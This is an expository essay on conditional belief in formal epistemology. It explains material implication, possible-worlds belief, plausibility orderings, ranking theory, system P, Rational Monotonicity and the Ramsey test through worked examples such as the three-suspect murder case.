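# Conditional belief as a plausibility ordering: the Ramsey test and when "if P, then A" counts as believed

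## Belief, possible worlds and material implication

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if P, then A", such as "if the train is on time, we'll be home by ten". Logicians call P the antecedent and A the consequent. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to believe a conditional. On one widely used account, a person believes "if P, then A" when A is true in all the most plausible possible situations in which P is true. On an older and simpler account, the person only has to believe that either P is false or A is true. The two accounts agree in some cases but not in others, and both start from the notion of a possible world.

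### Possible worlds and propositions

A possible world is a complete way things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea through Anne, who is working at her desk. Her immediate situation is part of a larger one, the house, which is part of a city, a planet, a solar system and so on. The situation that includes all the others is the actual world. Things might have gone differently. For example, a species that survived might have died out, or the losing side in a battle might have won. Each complete alternative is another possible world. In each world, every proposition is either true or false.

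Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are. David Lewis held that they are concrete universes, as real as this one, while others take them to be abstract objects. A theory of belief does not need to settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that most epistemologists assume only a set of possibilities, exactly one of which corresponds to the actual world. A worked example needs only a few worlds, each representing all the possibilities that differ only in irrelevant details.

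A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow is the set of worlds with rain tomorrow. Logical words then become operations on sets. "Not-P" is the set of worlds outside P, "P and A" is the set of worlds in both, and "P or A" is the set of worlds in at least one.

If a proposition is the set of possible worlds where it is true, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. Anyone who believes that it will be sunny tomorrow therefore also believes that it will not be not sunny. Some philosophers think such propositions are too coarse to be the objects of belief. For conditionals, the coarseness is mostly convenient, because "not-P or A" and "not both P and not-A" rule out the same worlds, so we don't need to ask which of the two a person has in mind.

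### Belief as truth in every live world

The standard treatment of belief in terms of possible worlds goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka divided worlds into those that fit an attitude, such as belief, and those that do not. The worlds that fit a person's beliefs are called live, and the believer treats each of them as a candidate for the actual world. A person believes a proposition exactly when it is true in every live world.

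The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates knowledge with an example that works equally well for belief. Zoe wonders what is in the yard. Only hens and dogs matter, so there are four possible worlds: one with a hen and a dog, one with only a hen, one with only a dog, and one with neither. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she hears clucking, so she dismisses the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she believes there is a hen. Only one of them contains a dog, so she neither believes there is a dog nor believes there is none.

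The actual world need not be one of the live worlds. If the clucking comes from a neighbour's radio and the yard is empty, Zoe still believes that there is a hen, but her belief is false. Logicians usually require at least one live world. If a person had none, no proposition would be false in any live world, so every proposition would be true in all of them, and the person would believe every proposition and its negation.

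The definition also idealises believers. If A follows logically from P, then every P-world is an A-world, so by this definition anyone who believes P also believes A, however long the proof. Hintikka himself pointed out that real people may fail to see that one complicated statement follows from another. This problem is called logical omniscience. The usual response in this field is to accept that the definition fits an ideal believer, one with no limits of memory or computing power. The theory of conditional belief keeps this idealisation and adds an ordering of all the worlds by plausibility, with the live worlds at the top.

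### The truth table of P ⊃ A

The simplest candidate for the meaning of "if P, then A" is material implication, P ⊃ A, which is false when P is true and A is false, and true otherwise.

| P | A | P ⊃ A |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Philo of Megara, an ancient Greek logician, proposed this reading. Frege, in *Begriffsschrift*, the 1879 book that founded modern logic, listed the same four combinations and introduced a sign that excludes just one of them. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell adopted the same definition in 1910, and it is now standard in logic textbooks.

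Logicians had three reasons for adopting material implication. The first is that it is truth-functional, meaning that the truth values of P and A always fix the truth value of the whole. A truth table with four rows allows sixteen truth functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) argues that only this one can serve as a truth-functional "if". The conditional has to be false when P is true and A is false, because otherwise one could not safely infer A from P and "if P, then A". The remark "if it's a square, it has four sides", made about a figure nobody has seen, covers the other three rows. It is true whether the figure is a square (both parts true), an oblong (only the consequent true) or a triangle (both parts false). So a conditional is sometimes true in each of these rows, and if the truth values of its parts alone determine its truth value,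 it is always true in them.

The second reason is economy, since defining P ⊃ A takes only "not" and "or": it means "not-P or A". As a set of worlds, it contains every world except those where P is true and A is false, and believing it means that none of those excluded worlds is live.

The third reason is that Frege wanted to find out how much of arithmetic follows from logic alone. For that he needed proofs without gaps, and ordinary German was too imprecise to supply them. In the preface he compared everyday language to the eye and his notation to a microscope, which is better for fine scientific work but useless for nearly everything else.

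Frege observed that a conditional with the consequent "3 × 7 = 21" holds whether the antecedent is that the sun is shining or anything else, and that one whose antecedent is the possibility of perpetual motion, which has to be denied, holds whatever the consequent. He offered "if" as a translation of his sign only for a third sort of case, in which one can make the judgement without knowing whether either part is true. His example was that if the moon is in quadrature with the sun, it appears as a semicircle. Even there, he conceded, his sign does not express the causal connection that "if" carries.

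### Three oddities

Outside mathematics, these features of material implication cause problems. One problem is that P ⊃ A follows from not-P. If we read "if P, then A" as P ⊃ A, then "she did not touch the wire" implies both that if she touched the wire she got a shock and that if she touched it she got no shock.

P ⊃ A also follows from A, whatever P may be. Suppose Sue is giving a lecture right now. On the material reading, "if Sue had a heart attack on her way to work, she is giving a lecture right now" is then true. Together, the two results imply a stranger one, which Hugh MacColl noticed in 1908: of any two sentences, at least one materially implies the other. For example, at least one of "if John is a physician, then he is red-haired" and "if John is red-haired, then he is a physician" is true. If John is not a physician, the first is true because its antecedent is false, and if he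 is one, the second is true because its consequent is true.

The remaining oddity concerns negation. P ⊃ A is false only when P is true and A is false, so denying it means asserting "P and not-A". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* cites the example "If God exists, all criminals will go to heaven", which one can deny without affirming that God exists. An atheist can deny it, and so can a believer who thinks some criminals won't go to heaven.

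The same holds for belief. Every world Zoe considers possible contains a hen, so she believes both the material implication "if there is no hen, there is a dog" and the material implication "if there is no hen, there is no dog". But she would hardly give both answers when asked what is in the yard if it isn't a hen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this mattered little to Frege because the problem arises in everyday matters, where people accept and reject things with less than certainty and constantly use conditionals whose antecedents they think unlikely. Someone leaving on a trip may say "I probably won't need to call, but if I do, I'll need a number". The same person would reject "if I do, I'll manage by telepathy". On the material reading, the thought that no call will be needed supports both conditionals equally, so a person who reasoned with ⊃ alone could not tell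 the sensible one from the silly one.

### True, believed, worth saying

When a conditional is true, when a person believes it, and when it is worth saying are three different questions that are easily confused. The last two often have different answers. Suppose I believe that tomorrow's match is off because all the players have flu. Then I also believe that if it rains, the match is off. But if someone asks about the match and I reply only "if it rains, the match is off", I mislead them, since they will conclude that whether it goes ahead depends on the weather. The philosopher Paul Grice emphasised such cases, and used the difference between what we believe and what is worth saying to defend material implication.

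In *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, Edgington (1986) uses an imaginary opinion poll before a British election to separate what someone believes from what would be helpful to say in conversation. The respondent answers "yes" to whatever he thinks true, "no" to whatever he thinks false and "no opinion" otherwise, whether or not the statement would be a helpful remark. He says yes to "Labour won't win". If he is consistent, he must then say yes to "either Labour won't win or the next government will dismantle the National Health Service", though it would be odd to volunteer this. Yet he says no to "if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service".

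If "if" were material implication, his last two answers would be a yes and a no to the same proposition. Worse, his "no" would commit him to holding that Labour will win and the Health Service will survive, when he has just said that Labour won't win. Edgington thinks he has clearly not contradicted himself, and most readers will probably agree, though the poll is a thought experiment whose force depends on their agreement. The respondent is confident but not certain that Labour will lose, which matters later. In Edgington's view, someone certain of it would have no obvious use for a conditional that begins "if Labour wins".

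Edgington, following the logician Ernest Adams, denies that conditionals are true or false, but accepts that people believe them, and believe some more firmly than others. So one can ask what it is to believe "if P, then A" before deciding what, if anything, would make it true. The plausibility account addresses this question about belief, which is also the subject here.

### Indicative and counterfactual conditionals

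All the conditionals so far have been indicative, not what philosophers call counterfactual or subjunctive. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is indicative, and its counterfactual partner is "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Somebody certainly killed Kennedy, so the indicative is safe to accept, but the counterfactual is doubtful because, as far as anyone knows, Oswald acted alone and nobody else would have fired if he hadn't. Philosophers usually credit the contrast to Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams used a different pair in 1970, in which one conditional concluded that Kennedy would be alive today and the other that he is alive today, and he called one justified and the other unjustified. He did not call them true and false because he did not think conditionals could be either.

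The label "counterfactual" is a little misleading, since the antecedent may turn out to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), a doctor might support a diagnosis by saying that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown just the symptoms he shows now. Material implication was never a serious candidate for analysing counterfactuals, because it would make every counterfactual with a false antecedent true.

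For Edgington the difference lies in the kind of supposing. Looking at a carpet that is plainly not red, she may say that if it had been red, it would have matched the curtains. Here she assumes that her eyes are right. She may also say that if it is red, she has gone colour-blind or is suffering from some delusion, and now she is supposing that her eyes are wrong. The second remark is a sensible indicative conditional, although she disbelieves its antecedent. She cannot assess it using her live worlds, because the carpet is not red in any of them. She has to consider worlds she has set aside, and she needs a way to decide which of those to take seriously first.

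## Conditional belief as a comparison of plausibility

A believer who rejects the antecedent of a conditional needs a way to rank the worlds she has set aside. A plausibility ordering ranks all possible worlds by how plausible she finds them, with the live worlds first. For any two worlds, either one is more plausible than the other or they tie. The ordering is also transitive, so if u is at least as plausible as v, and v is at least as plausible as w, then u is at least as plausible as w.

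A person believes A given P, written B(A | P), when A is true in all the most plausible worlds in which P is true. We can check this by crossing out every world where P is false, keeping the rest in order, and seeing whether A is true in all the most plausible worlds that remain. If P is true in every world, nothing gets crossed out, so plain belief is conditional belief with a trivial antecedent. Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015), in *Revisable Justified Belief*, describe a belief conditional on P as one the person would hold if she revised her beliefs only as much as needed to believe P.

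### The butler, the gardener and the cook

Suppose a detective is certain that exactly one of three people, the butler, the gardener and the cook, committed a murder. We can then represent the possibilities with three worlds, one for each suspect. She finds the butler's guilt most plausible, then the gardener's, then the cook's. More plausible worlds get lower ranks. A world of rank 0 would not surprise her, and higher ranks mean greater surprise. A second detective suspects the butler and the gardener equally.

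| Who did it | First detective | Second detective |
|---|---|---|
| butler | 0 | 0 |
| gardener | 1 | 0 |
| cook | 2 | 1 |

The first detective has one live world, so she believes that the butler did it and that the other two did not. The antecedent "the butler did not do it" rules out the butler's world, leaving the gardener's at rank 1 and the cook's at rank 2. The gardener's world is the most plausible one left, so she believes "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". She also believes "if the butler didn't do it, the cook didn't either", and she does not believe "if the butler didn't do it, the cook did". Zoe, listening for hens, could not choose this way because she had only her live worlds to consider.

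The second detective has two live worlds. She believes that the cook didn't do it and that either the butler or the gardener did, but she has no belief about which. Without the butler's world, the gardener's is at rank 0 and the cook's at rank 1, so she too believes "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". She only has to narrow down her live worlds, whereas the first detective has to consider worlds that aren't live for her.

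People with the same plain beliefs can have different conditional beliefs. Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, in *Bisimulation for single-agent plausibility models*, compare two three-world models that differ only in the order of the second and third worlds. In the murder case, this would be like comparing the first detective with a colleague who ranks the butler at 0, the cook at 1 and the gardener at 2. The two have the same plain beliefs and rule out the same possibilities. But if they hear that the butler is innocent, the first detective will suspect the gardener and the colleague will suspect the cook. Their conditional beliefs differ in this way even before they hear the news.

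### Comparing two ranks

The definition mentions all the most plausible P-worlds, but with finitely many ranked worlds a single comparison is enough. Let the rank of a proposition be the lowest rank of any world in it, so that a proposition is as plausible as its most plausible world. If P is possible, then B(A | P) holds exactly when

rank(P and A) < rank(P and not-A).

"If P, then A" counts as believed when the most plausible world where P and A are both true is more plausible than the most plausible world where P is true and A is false.

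To see why, let n be the lowest rank of any P-world. Suppose that B(A | P) holds. Then every P-world at rank n is an A-world, so rank(P and A) is n. Any world where P is true and A is false has a higher rank, so rank(P and not-A) is greater than n. Now suppose that rank(P and A) is lower than rank(P and not-A). Every P-world belongs to one of these two propositions, so n is the lower of their ranks, which is rank(P and A). Since rank(P and not-A) is greater than n, every P-world at rank n is an A-world, and B(A | P) holds. If there are no worlds where P is true and A is false, "P and not-A" has infinite rank by convention, and the inequality still holds. Kern-Isberner, in *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation*, states the result as a lemma and calls the proof immediate.

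For the first detective, "the butler didn't do it and the gardener did" has rank 1, and "the butler didn't do it and neither did the gardener" has rank 2, because only the cook's world is left. Since 1 is less than 2, she believes the conditional.

The two ranks can also be equal. Suppose a third detective puts the butler at 0 and both the gardener and the cook at 1. The best worlds where the butler is innocent include one where the gardener is guilty and one where the gardener is innocent. So this detective believes neither "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" nor "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener didn't". Not believing "if P, then A" is therefore different from believing "if P, then not-A". It is also different from believing "P and not-A", the negation of the material implication, because this detective still thinks the butler did it.

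### Impossible antecedents and endless descent

If P is true in no world, there are no most plausible P-worlds, so every proposition is vacuously true in all of them. By the definition, the person then believes everything given P, including contradictions. Comparing ranks does not give this result, because both ranks are infinite and neither is lower, so the usual formulation adds that B(A | P) also holds whenever P is impossible. "A stranger did it" is impossible for the detectives because it is true in none of their three worlds. A more cautious model would include a world where a stranger did it and give that world a high but finite rank.

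Baltag and Smets use the vacuous case to define a strong sense of knowledge, in which a person knows A if they believe a contradiction given not-A. This can happen only when the person's plausibility ordering contains no world in which A is false. On this definition, each detective knows that one of the three suspects did it, but the first detective only believes that the butler did it.

Infinite sets of worlds raise another difficulty, since P may have no most plausible worlds even when it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Lewis, who was concerned with counterfactuals, but the same difficulty arises for belief. Suppose someone thinks Fred is shorter than two metres, and finds heights above two metres less plausible the greater they are. Then 2.01 metres is more plausible than 2.02, 2.001 is more plausible still, and so on without end. Read literally,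 the definition counts this person as believing that if Fred is taller than two metres, he is taller than three, because there are no most plausible worlds in which this could be false.

Lewis's remedy was to ask what happens far enough up the order. If all worlds are comparable, a person believes A given a possible P when P and A are both true in some world and A is true in every P-world at least as plausible as that one. Take the world where Fred is 2.05 metres tall. In every world at least as plausible where he is taller than two metres, he is at most 2.05 metres tall. So, given that Fred is taller than two metres, the person believes that he is shorter than 2.1 metres and does not believe that he is taller than three. This condition agrees with the original definition if there are best P-worlds, as most researchers assume. Ranking worlds by whole numbers from 0 upwards avoids the problem,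 because every non-empty set of such numbers has a smallest member.

The assumption excludes some beliefs that look reasonable. In *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited*, Friedman, Halpern and Koller describe a lottery in which a person believes of each participant that they won't win, but also believes that somebody will. In any most plausible world, every participant would lose and yet somebody would win, which is impossible. If the lottery is infinite, the two beliefs can be consistent, but only if there are no most plausible worlds. On the literal definition, the person would then believe everything. Friedman and colleagues avoid this by comparing the plausibility of whole propositions instead of relying on most plausible worlds.

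### What the main versions add

In 1988 the logician Adam Grove adapted a picture of Lewis's in which worlds lie on concentric spheres. Grove's spheres represent the plausibility ordering, with the most plausible worlds on the innermost sphere, less plausible ones further out, and equally plausible ones on the same sphere. Supposing P means considering only the P-worlds on the smallest sphere that has any. Grove showed that such spheres correspond to a standard list of postulates for belief revision.

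Spheres put worlds in order but do not measure the distances between them. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced numbers in the 1980s, in what is now called ranking theory. Spohn (2015), in *Conditionals*, gives the axioms. The set of all worlds has rank 0, the empty set has infinite rank, and the rank of "A or C" is the lower of the ranks of A and C. A proposition's rank is the degree to which the person disbelieves it, so that rank 0 means no disbelief. She believes A when not-A has a rank above 0. If the rank of P is finite, the conditional rank of A given P is

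rank(A | P) = rank(P and A) − rank(P).

Spohn finds the formula intuitive when it is rearranged so that one's disbelief in "P and A" equals one's disbelief in P plus one's disbelief in A given P. For the first detective, "the butler didn't do it" has rank 1. Given that, the gardener's guilt has rank 1 − 1 = 0 and the cook's guilt has rank 2 − 1 = 1. The gardener's innocence also has conditional rank 1, since the butler and the gardener are both innocent only in the cook's world. B(A | P) holds when rank(not-A | P) is above 0, so she again believes, to degree 1, that the gardener did it if the butler didn't.

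Given any P of finite rank, the formula assigns rank 0 to either A or not-A, so nobody can disbelieve both at once. Spohn shows that, given the formula for conditional ranks, this requirement is equivalent to the axiom about "or". He concludes that ranking theory assumes essentially nothing beyond consistency under every supposition the person considers possible.

The distances matter when beliefs change more than once. Suppose the gardener produces an alibi that raises the rank of the gardener's world from 1 to 4. If the cook's world is at rank 2, the cook becomes the most plausible culprit after the butler, but if it is at rank 5, the gardener still comes second. The three worlds start in the same order in both cases, so the order alone cannot determine who comes second after the alibi. Spohn objected that the older theory of belief revision accounted for the first change of belief but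 not for later ones. The *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) also uses degrees, counting the weakest degree of acceptance as belief and the strongest as complete certainty.

The computer scientists Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern use plausibility measures to model belief in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*. A plausibility measure assigns each set of worlds a value, which need not be a number. The values need only be partially ordered, so two of them may be incomparable. The only basic requirement is that a set be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. A person believes A given P when "P and A" has a higher value than "P and not-A", or when P is impossible. Ranking functions and probabilities are special cases of plausibility measures.

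This is too general for belief without a further condition. Suppose a detective gives the butler probability 0.4 and the gardener and the cook 0.3 each. If believing something meant finding it more probable than its negation, she would believe that the gardener is innocent (0.7) and that the cook is innocent (0.7), but not that both are (0.4). To exclude such cases, Friedman and Halpern require that, for any three sets X, Y and Z with no worlds in common, if "X or Y" is more plausible than Z, and "X or Z" is more plausible than Y, then X alone is more plausible than "Y or Z". The detective's probabilities violate this when X contains the world where the butler is guilty, and Y and Z contain the worlds where the gardener and the cook are. Ranking functions satisfy it because a set is only as plausible as its most plausible world, and when the two premises hold, the most plausible world of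 all must be in X.

Friedman and Halpern also dropped the assumption that a person has just one plausibility measure and is aware of it. For example, Alice may not know whether it typically rains in San Francisco in the summer. To represent this, they let her consider several measures possible, and count her as believing something only if it is more plausible than its negation on all of them. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) starts from the plausibility of one event given another rather than the plausibility of single events, and again requires only that the values be partially ordered.

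Conditional doxastic logic, where "doxastic" means "concerning belief", expresses conditional belief in a formal language. Oliver Board first studied it under another name. Its formulas can describe beliefs about conditional beliefs. Under one axiom, if the first detective believes A given P, she believes that she does, whatever else she supposes. With a separate ordering for each person, the language can also describe what one detective would believe about another's suspicions if the butler turned out to be innocent. Baltag and colleagues attach a reason to each conditional belief, written as a term that records how the person derived it.

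*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) still uses this definition. It models how Alice responds to something Bob tells her, and she believes whatever is true in her most plausible worlds. Any two worlds in its models must be comparable in plausibility. According to a footnote, this is more restrictive than usual but justified for a framework that leaves out knowledge.

### Plausibility is not similarity

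Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had used orderings of worlds to say when counterfactuals are true. Their orderings rank worlds by similarity to a given world, usually the actual one. Roughly, "if it had been that P, it would have been that A" is true when A is true in the P-worlds most similar to the actual world. Conditional belief has nearly the same formal structure, so the two are easy to confuse, but the Kennedy conditionals show how they differ.

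In *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, Lindström and Rabinowicz consider someone who agrees with the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into the assassination, that Oswald killed Kennedy and that nobody else would have done so. This person accepts the indicative conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but rejects the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." In the relevant worlds where Oswald isn't the killer, either someone else killed Kennedy or nobody did and he survived the day.

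The person finds the worlds with another killer far more plausible than the worlds where Kennedy survived, because they require her to be wrong only about who fired, not about whether the president died. In the order of similarity, the worlds where Kennedy survived come first. If Oswald in fact acted alone, a world where he misses or doesn't shoot departs less from history than one with a second assassin. Because the two orders differ, the person can consistently accept one conditional and reject the other.

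Lindström and Rabinowicz call conditionals of the first kind epistemic, because they express how a person would change her beliefs given new information. They call those of the second kind ontic, because they concern what would be the case if the facts were different. Grammar does not always show which kind a conditional is. Lindström and Rabinowicz cite the linguist V. H. Dudman's observation that "if Oswald does not kill Kennedy, then no one else will", said before the event, looks indicative but makes the same claim as the corresponding counterfactual said afterwards.

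The orderings also differ in where they place the actual world. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals makes each world more similar to itself than any other world is. So if P is true and "if it had been that P, it would have been that A" is true, A must be true as well. But a believer may be mistaken, and the actual world may lie far down her plausibility ordering, so she can believe "if P, then A" when P is true and A is false. For example, the first detective may firmly believe that the gardener did it if the butler didn't, when in fact the butler is innocent and the cook is guilty. Spohn finds that, for conditionals that contain no other conditionals, ranking functions obey Lewis's basic logic but not the principles that put each world closest to itself.

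Stalnaker assumed that there is never more than one closest P-world, so either "if P, then A" or "if P, then not-A" is always true. Lewis allowed several P-worlds to tie for closest. For belief, Lewis's choice is clearly better, because people often have no view about what is the case if P, as the third detective has none about the gardener.

### The rules of system P

In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor collected a set of rules, now known as system P, for drawing plausible but fallible conclusions. B(A | P) satisfies all of them.

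| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Given P, you believe P. |
| Left Logical Equivalence | If P and Q are true in the same worlds, you believe the same things given either. |
| Right Weakening | If you believe A given P, and A entails C, you believe C given P. |
| And | If you believe A given P and C given P, you believe "A and C" given P. |
| Or | If you believe A given P and A given Q, you believe A given "P or Q". |
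| Cautious Monotonicity | If you believe A given P and Q given P, you believe A given "P and Q". |

Most of these follow directly from the definition. The Or rule, which permits reasoning by cases, holds because a most plausible world in "P or Q" is either a most plausible P-world or a most plausible Q-world, and A is true in both kinds. Cautious Monotonicity holds because if the most plausible P-worlds are all Q-worlds, they are also the most plausible worlds where P and Q are both true.

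The word "cautious" is there because one cannot add just any Q. The first detective believes that the gardener did it given that the butler didn't, but not given that neither the butler nor the gardener did it. If a logic allowed every strengthening of the antecedent, her sensible belief would imply an absurd one. Inferences that chain conditionals or swap their parts around fail for related reasons.

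Friedman and Halpern explain why so many theories lead to the same rules. They prove that a class of plausibility measures obeys system P exactly when all its members satisfy the condition on X, Y and Z given above and a minor condition that the union of two wholly implausible sets is also wholly implausible. Rankings, partial orderings and sequences of probabilities that approach certainty represent uncertainty differently, but they all meet these conditions.

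Some philosophers dispute the rules themselves. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2025) question Right Weakening in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*. If a conditional means that P supports A, then P may support A without supporting some weaker consequence of A, such as a logical truth, which needs no support. This is more an objection to treating "if" as a comparison of plausibility than to the rule as a claim about B(A | P), because if A is true in all the most plausible P-worlds, so is everything that A entails. In *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation*, Rott (2004) argues that a puzzle from the theory of rational choice also arises for belief, so that several widely held principles fail in ordinary reasoning.

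### Rational Monotonicity

When any two worlds are comparable, conditional belief obeys a stronger rule than Cautious Monotonicity, called Rational Monotonicity: if you believe A given P, and you do not believe not-Q given P, then you believe A given "P and Q". Cautious Monotonicity lets you add Q to the supposition only if you believe Q given P. In an example from the logician James Delgrande, you believe that a bird flies if it is a raven, and you do not believe that ravens are not black. By Rational Monotonicity, you should then believe that it flies if it is a black raven. To reach the same conclusion by Cautious Monotonicity, you would also have to believe that ravens are black.

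The proof uses comparability. If you do not believe not-Q given P, then Q is true in at least one of the best P-worlds, w. Any other world where P and Q are both true is comparable with w, and it cannot be more plausible because w is a best P-world. It therefore either ties with w, and is also a best P-world, or is less plausible than w. So the best worlds where P and Q are both true are all among the best P-worlds, and A is true in all of those. Lehmann and Magidor proved in 1992 that system P with Rational Monotonicity is exactly the logic of ranked models, in which every state has a rank in a single linear order.

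*Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024) describes the following case. You believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Now suppose that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. You no longer believe that Verdi is Italian, since both might be French, or that Bizet is French, since both might be Italian. But you still believe that Satie is French, because the supposition doesn't bear on him. You also have to leave open whether Verdi and Satie are compatriots, since they would be if Verdi were French.

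If you also suppose that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, then all three composers have the same nationality. Stalnaker thinks you should no longer believe that Satie is French, because all three might be Italian. But Rational Monotonicity requires you to keep that belief, because you held it given the first supposition and did not rule out the second.

The conflict comes from three worlds, described here by how they differ from what you originally believed:

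- Verdi is French too, so all three are French. You were wrong only about Verdi.
- Bizet is Italian too, and Satie is French. You were wrong only about Bizet.
- All three are Italian. You were wrong about both Bizet and Satie.

Suppose you believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Given that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, the most plausible worlds are the two where you made only one mistake, so either Verdi is French or Bizet is Italian. If every two worlds are comparable, these two must tie, because you have no view about which mistake you made. The world with three Italians is less plausible than the one where your only mistake is about Bizet, since it contains that mistake and one more. Because of the tie, it is also less plausible than the world with three Frenchmen. So you believe that if all three composers are compatriots, they are French.

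A defender of the rule can accept this conclusion. If all three composers are French, you made one mistake, whereas if all three are Italian, you made two, and it seems reasonable to prefer the explanation with fewer mistakes. Stalnaker's verdict is right only for someone who will not weigh one mistake about Verdi against two about Bizet and Satie. Such a person can still be rational, particularly if the evidence about Verdi was of a different kind. So the example shows that Rational Monotonicity relies on a substantial assumption, that people can compare all their worlds, but it does not refute the rule for those who can.

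### When some worlds are incomparable

In a partial ordering, two worlds may be neither tied nor ranked one above the other. The best P-worlds are those for which no other P-world is more plausible. Suppose one composer world is more plausible than another exactly when its mistakes are a proper subset of the other's. The world with three Italians is still less plausible than the one where only Bizet is mistakenly Italian, but no longer comparable with the one where all three are French. Given that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, the best worlds are still those with a single mistake, and Satie is French in both. Given that all three are compatriots, neither remaining world is more plausible than the other, so you suspend judgement about Satie, as Stalnaker thought you should.

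System P still holds when the ordering is partial, provided that there are no endless descents, but Rational Monotonicity does not. Even its simplest case fails, since a person may believe A, leave Q open, and still not believe A given Q. This can happen when A is false at a Q-world that is less plausible than some world without Q, but not less plausible than any other Q-world. That world does not count against believing A, but it does count against believing A given Q. Partial orderings therefore violate the Preservation principle of belief revision. They also cannot be represented by giving each world a single numerical rank, because any two numbers are comparable.

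They also support fewer conclusions. Friedman and Halpern illustrate this with a full adder, a circuit with two XOR gates, two AND gates and one OR gate. An engineer expects all five to work. She then sets the inputs and gets the wrong value on both outputs. A fault in the first XOR gate would explain this. So would faults in the second XOR gate and the OR gate together, or in the second XOR gate and the second AND gate together. If she ranks worlds by the number of faulty gates, she believes, given these readings, that the first XOR gate is broken. But this ranking assumes that all gates are equally likely to fail. Without that assumption, she can rank one set of faults as more plausible than another only when the first is a proper subset of the second. None of the three explanations contains another, so she believes only that one of them is correct.

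Some orderings lie between the two. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) replaces the usual ranking with interval orders, in which each world occupies a range of plausibility instead of a point, and one world is more plausible than another only if their ranges do not overlap. Interval orders can handle the composers example. Suppose the world where all three are French has a wide range that overlaps the ranges of both the world where only Satie is French and the world where all three are Italian. Suppose also that the world where only Satie is French is more plausible than the one where all three are Italian. You then believe that Satie is French given that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, but not given that all three are.

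Comparability guarantees Rational Monotonicity, but Rational Monotonicity can also hold without it. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) examines a way of revising beliefs based on propositions whose probability stays high given new information. This method obeys Rational Monotonicity even though no plausibility ordering, total or partial, can reproduce it by selecting the best worlds.

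## The Ramsey test, and the difference between supposing and learning

The definition of B(A | P) makes precise an older way to find out whether you believe "if P, then A", which is to suppose P and see whether you then believe A. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested this in a footnote to "General Propositions and Causality", a 1929 essay published after his death. Philosophers now call it the Ramsey test. The test gives wrong answers when we confuse supposing P with learning P.

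### Ramsey's footnote

In the footnote, two people are arguing about whether A will hold if P does, and both are in doubt about P. Ramsey describes them as adding P "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about A on that basis. Because they are in doubt about P, they can add it without giving up a belief. They add it only hypothetically, so they don't come to believe it.

Ramsey then remarks that "in a sense" the conditionals "if P, then A" and "if P, then not-A" contradict each other. The material implications P ⊃ A and P ⊃ not-A do not, since both are true whenever P is false. But once two people have added P, they disagree if one accepts A and the other accepts not-A. Ramsey needs the qualifier "in a sense" because a person may accept neither conditional, like the detective who ranked the gardener and the cook equally. Willer (2010), in *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test*,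 follows Horacio Arló-Costa and Isaac Levi in drawing only the weaker requirement that nobody in doubt about P can accept both.

In the next sentence, Ramsey says that the two people are fixing their degrees of belief in A given P. Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington built their theories of conditionals on this sentence. They take a degree of belief in A given P to be a conditional probability, which is the probability of "P and A" divided by the probability of P. If P has probability 0.4 and "P and A" has probability 0.3, the probability of A given P is 0.75 and the probability of not-A given P is 0.25. These two always add up to 1, so a person who becomes more confident that if P, then A becomes less confident that if P, then not-A.

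Later writers often leave out the end of the footnote. Ramsey continues that if P turns out false, these degrees of belief are "rendered void". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who compared a conditional to a bet. If I bet that a card will be a king on the condition that it is a club, and it turns out to be a heart, the bet is off. Ramsey then considers someone who is already certain that P is false. For this person the question no longer means anything, "except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses". Conditional probability cannot explain this exception, because calculating it would mean dividing by the probability of P, which is zero.

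### Rules for judging

Ramsey held that conditionals rest on general rules of inference, which he called variable hypotheticals. To accept that all men are mortal is to be ready to regard any man one meets as mortal, not to believe a long list of statements about particular men. By contrast, "everyone in Cambridge voted for this motion" sums up a finite list of voters, so it does not support the claim that a woman who stayed away would have voted for it if she had come. Ramsey called variable hypotheticals rules for judging and denied that they are judgements. One cannot negate such a rule, but one can disagree with it by declining to adopt it. He used this to explain how two people can agree on all the facts about an uneaten cake but disagree about whether eating it would have made someone ill.

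On this account, "if P, then A" means that A can be inferred from P together with certain facts and laws that the speaker leaves unstated but the context indicates. For example, someone who believes that a match is dry, and accepts the rule that dry matches light when struck, believes "if the match is struck, it will light". Someone who accepts the rule but thinks the match is wet does not believe this conditional.

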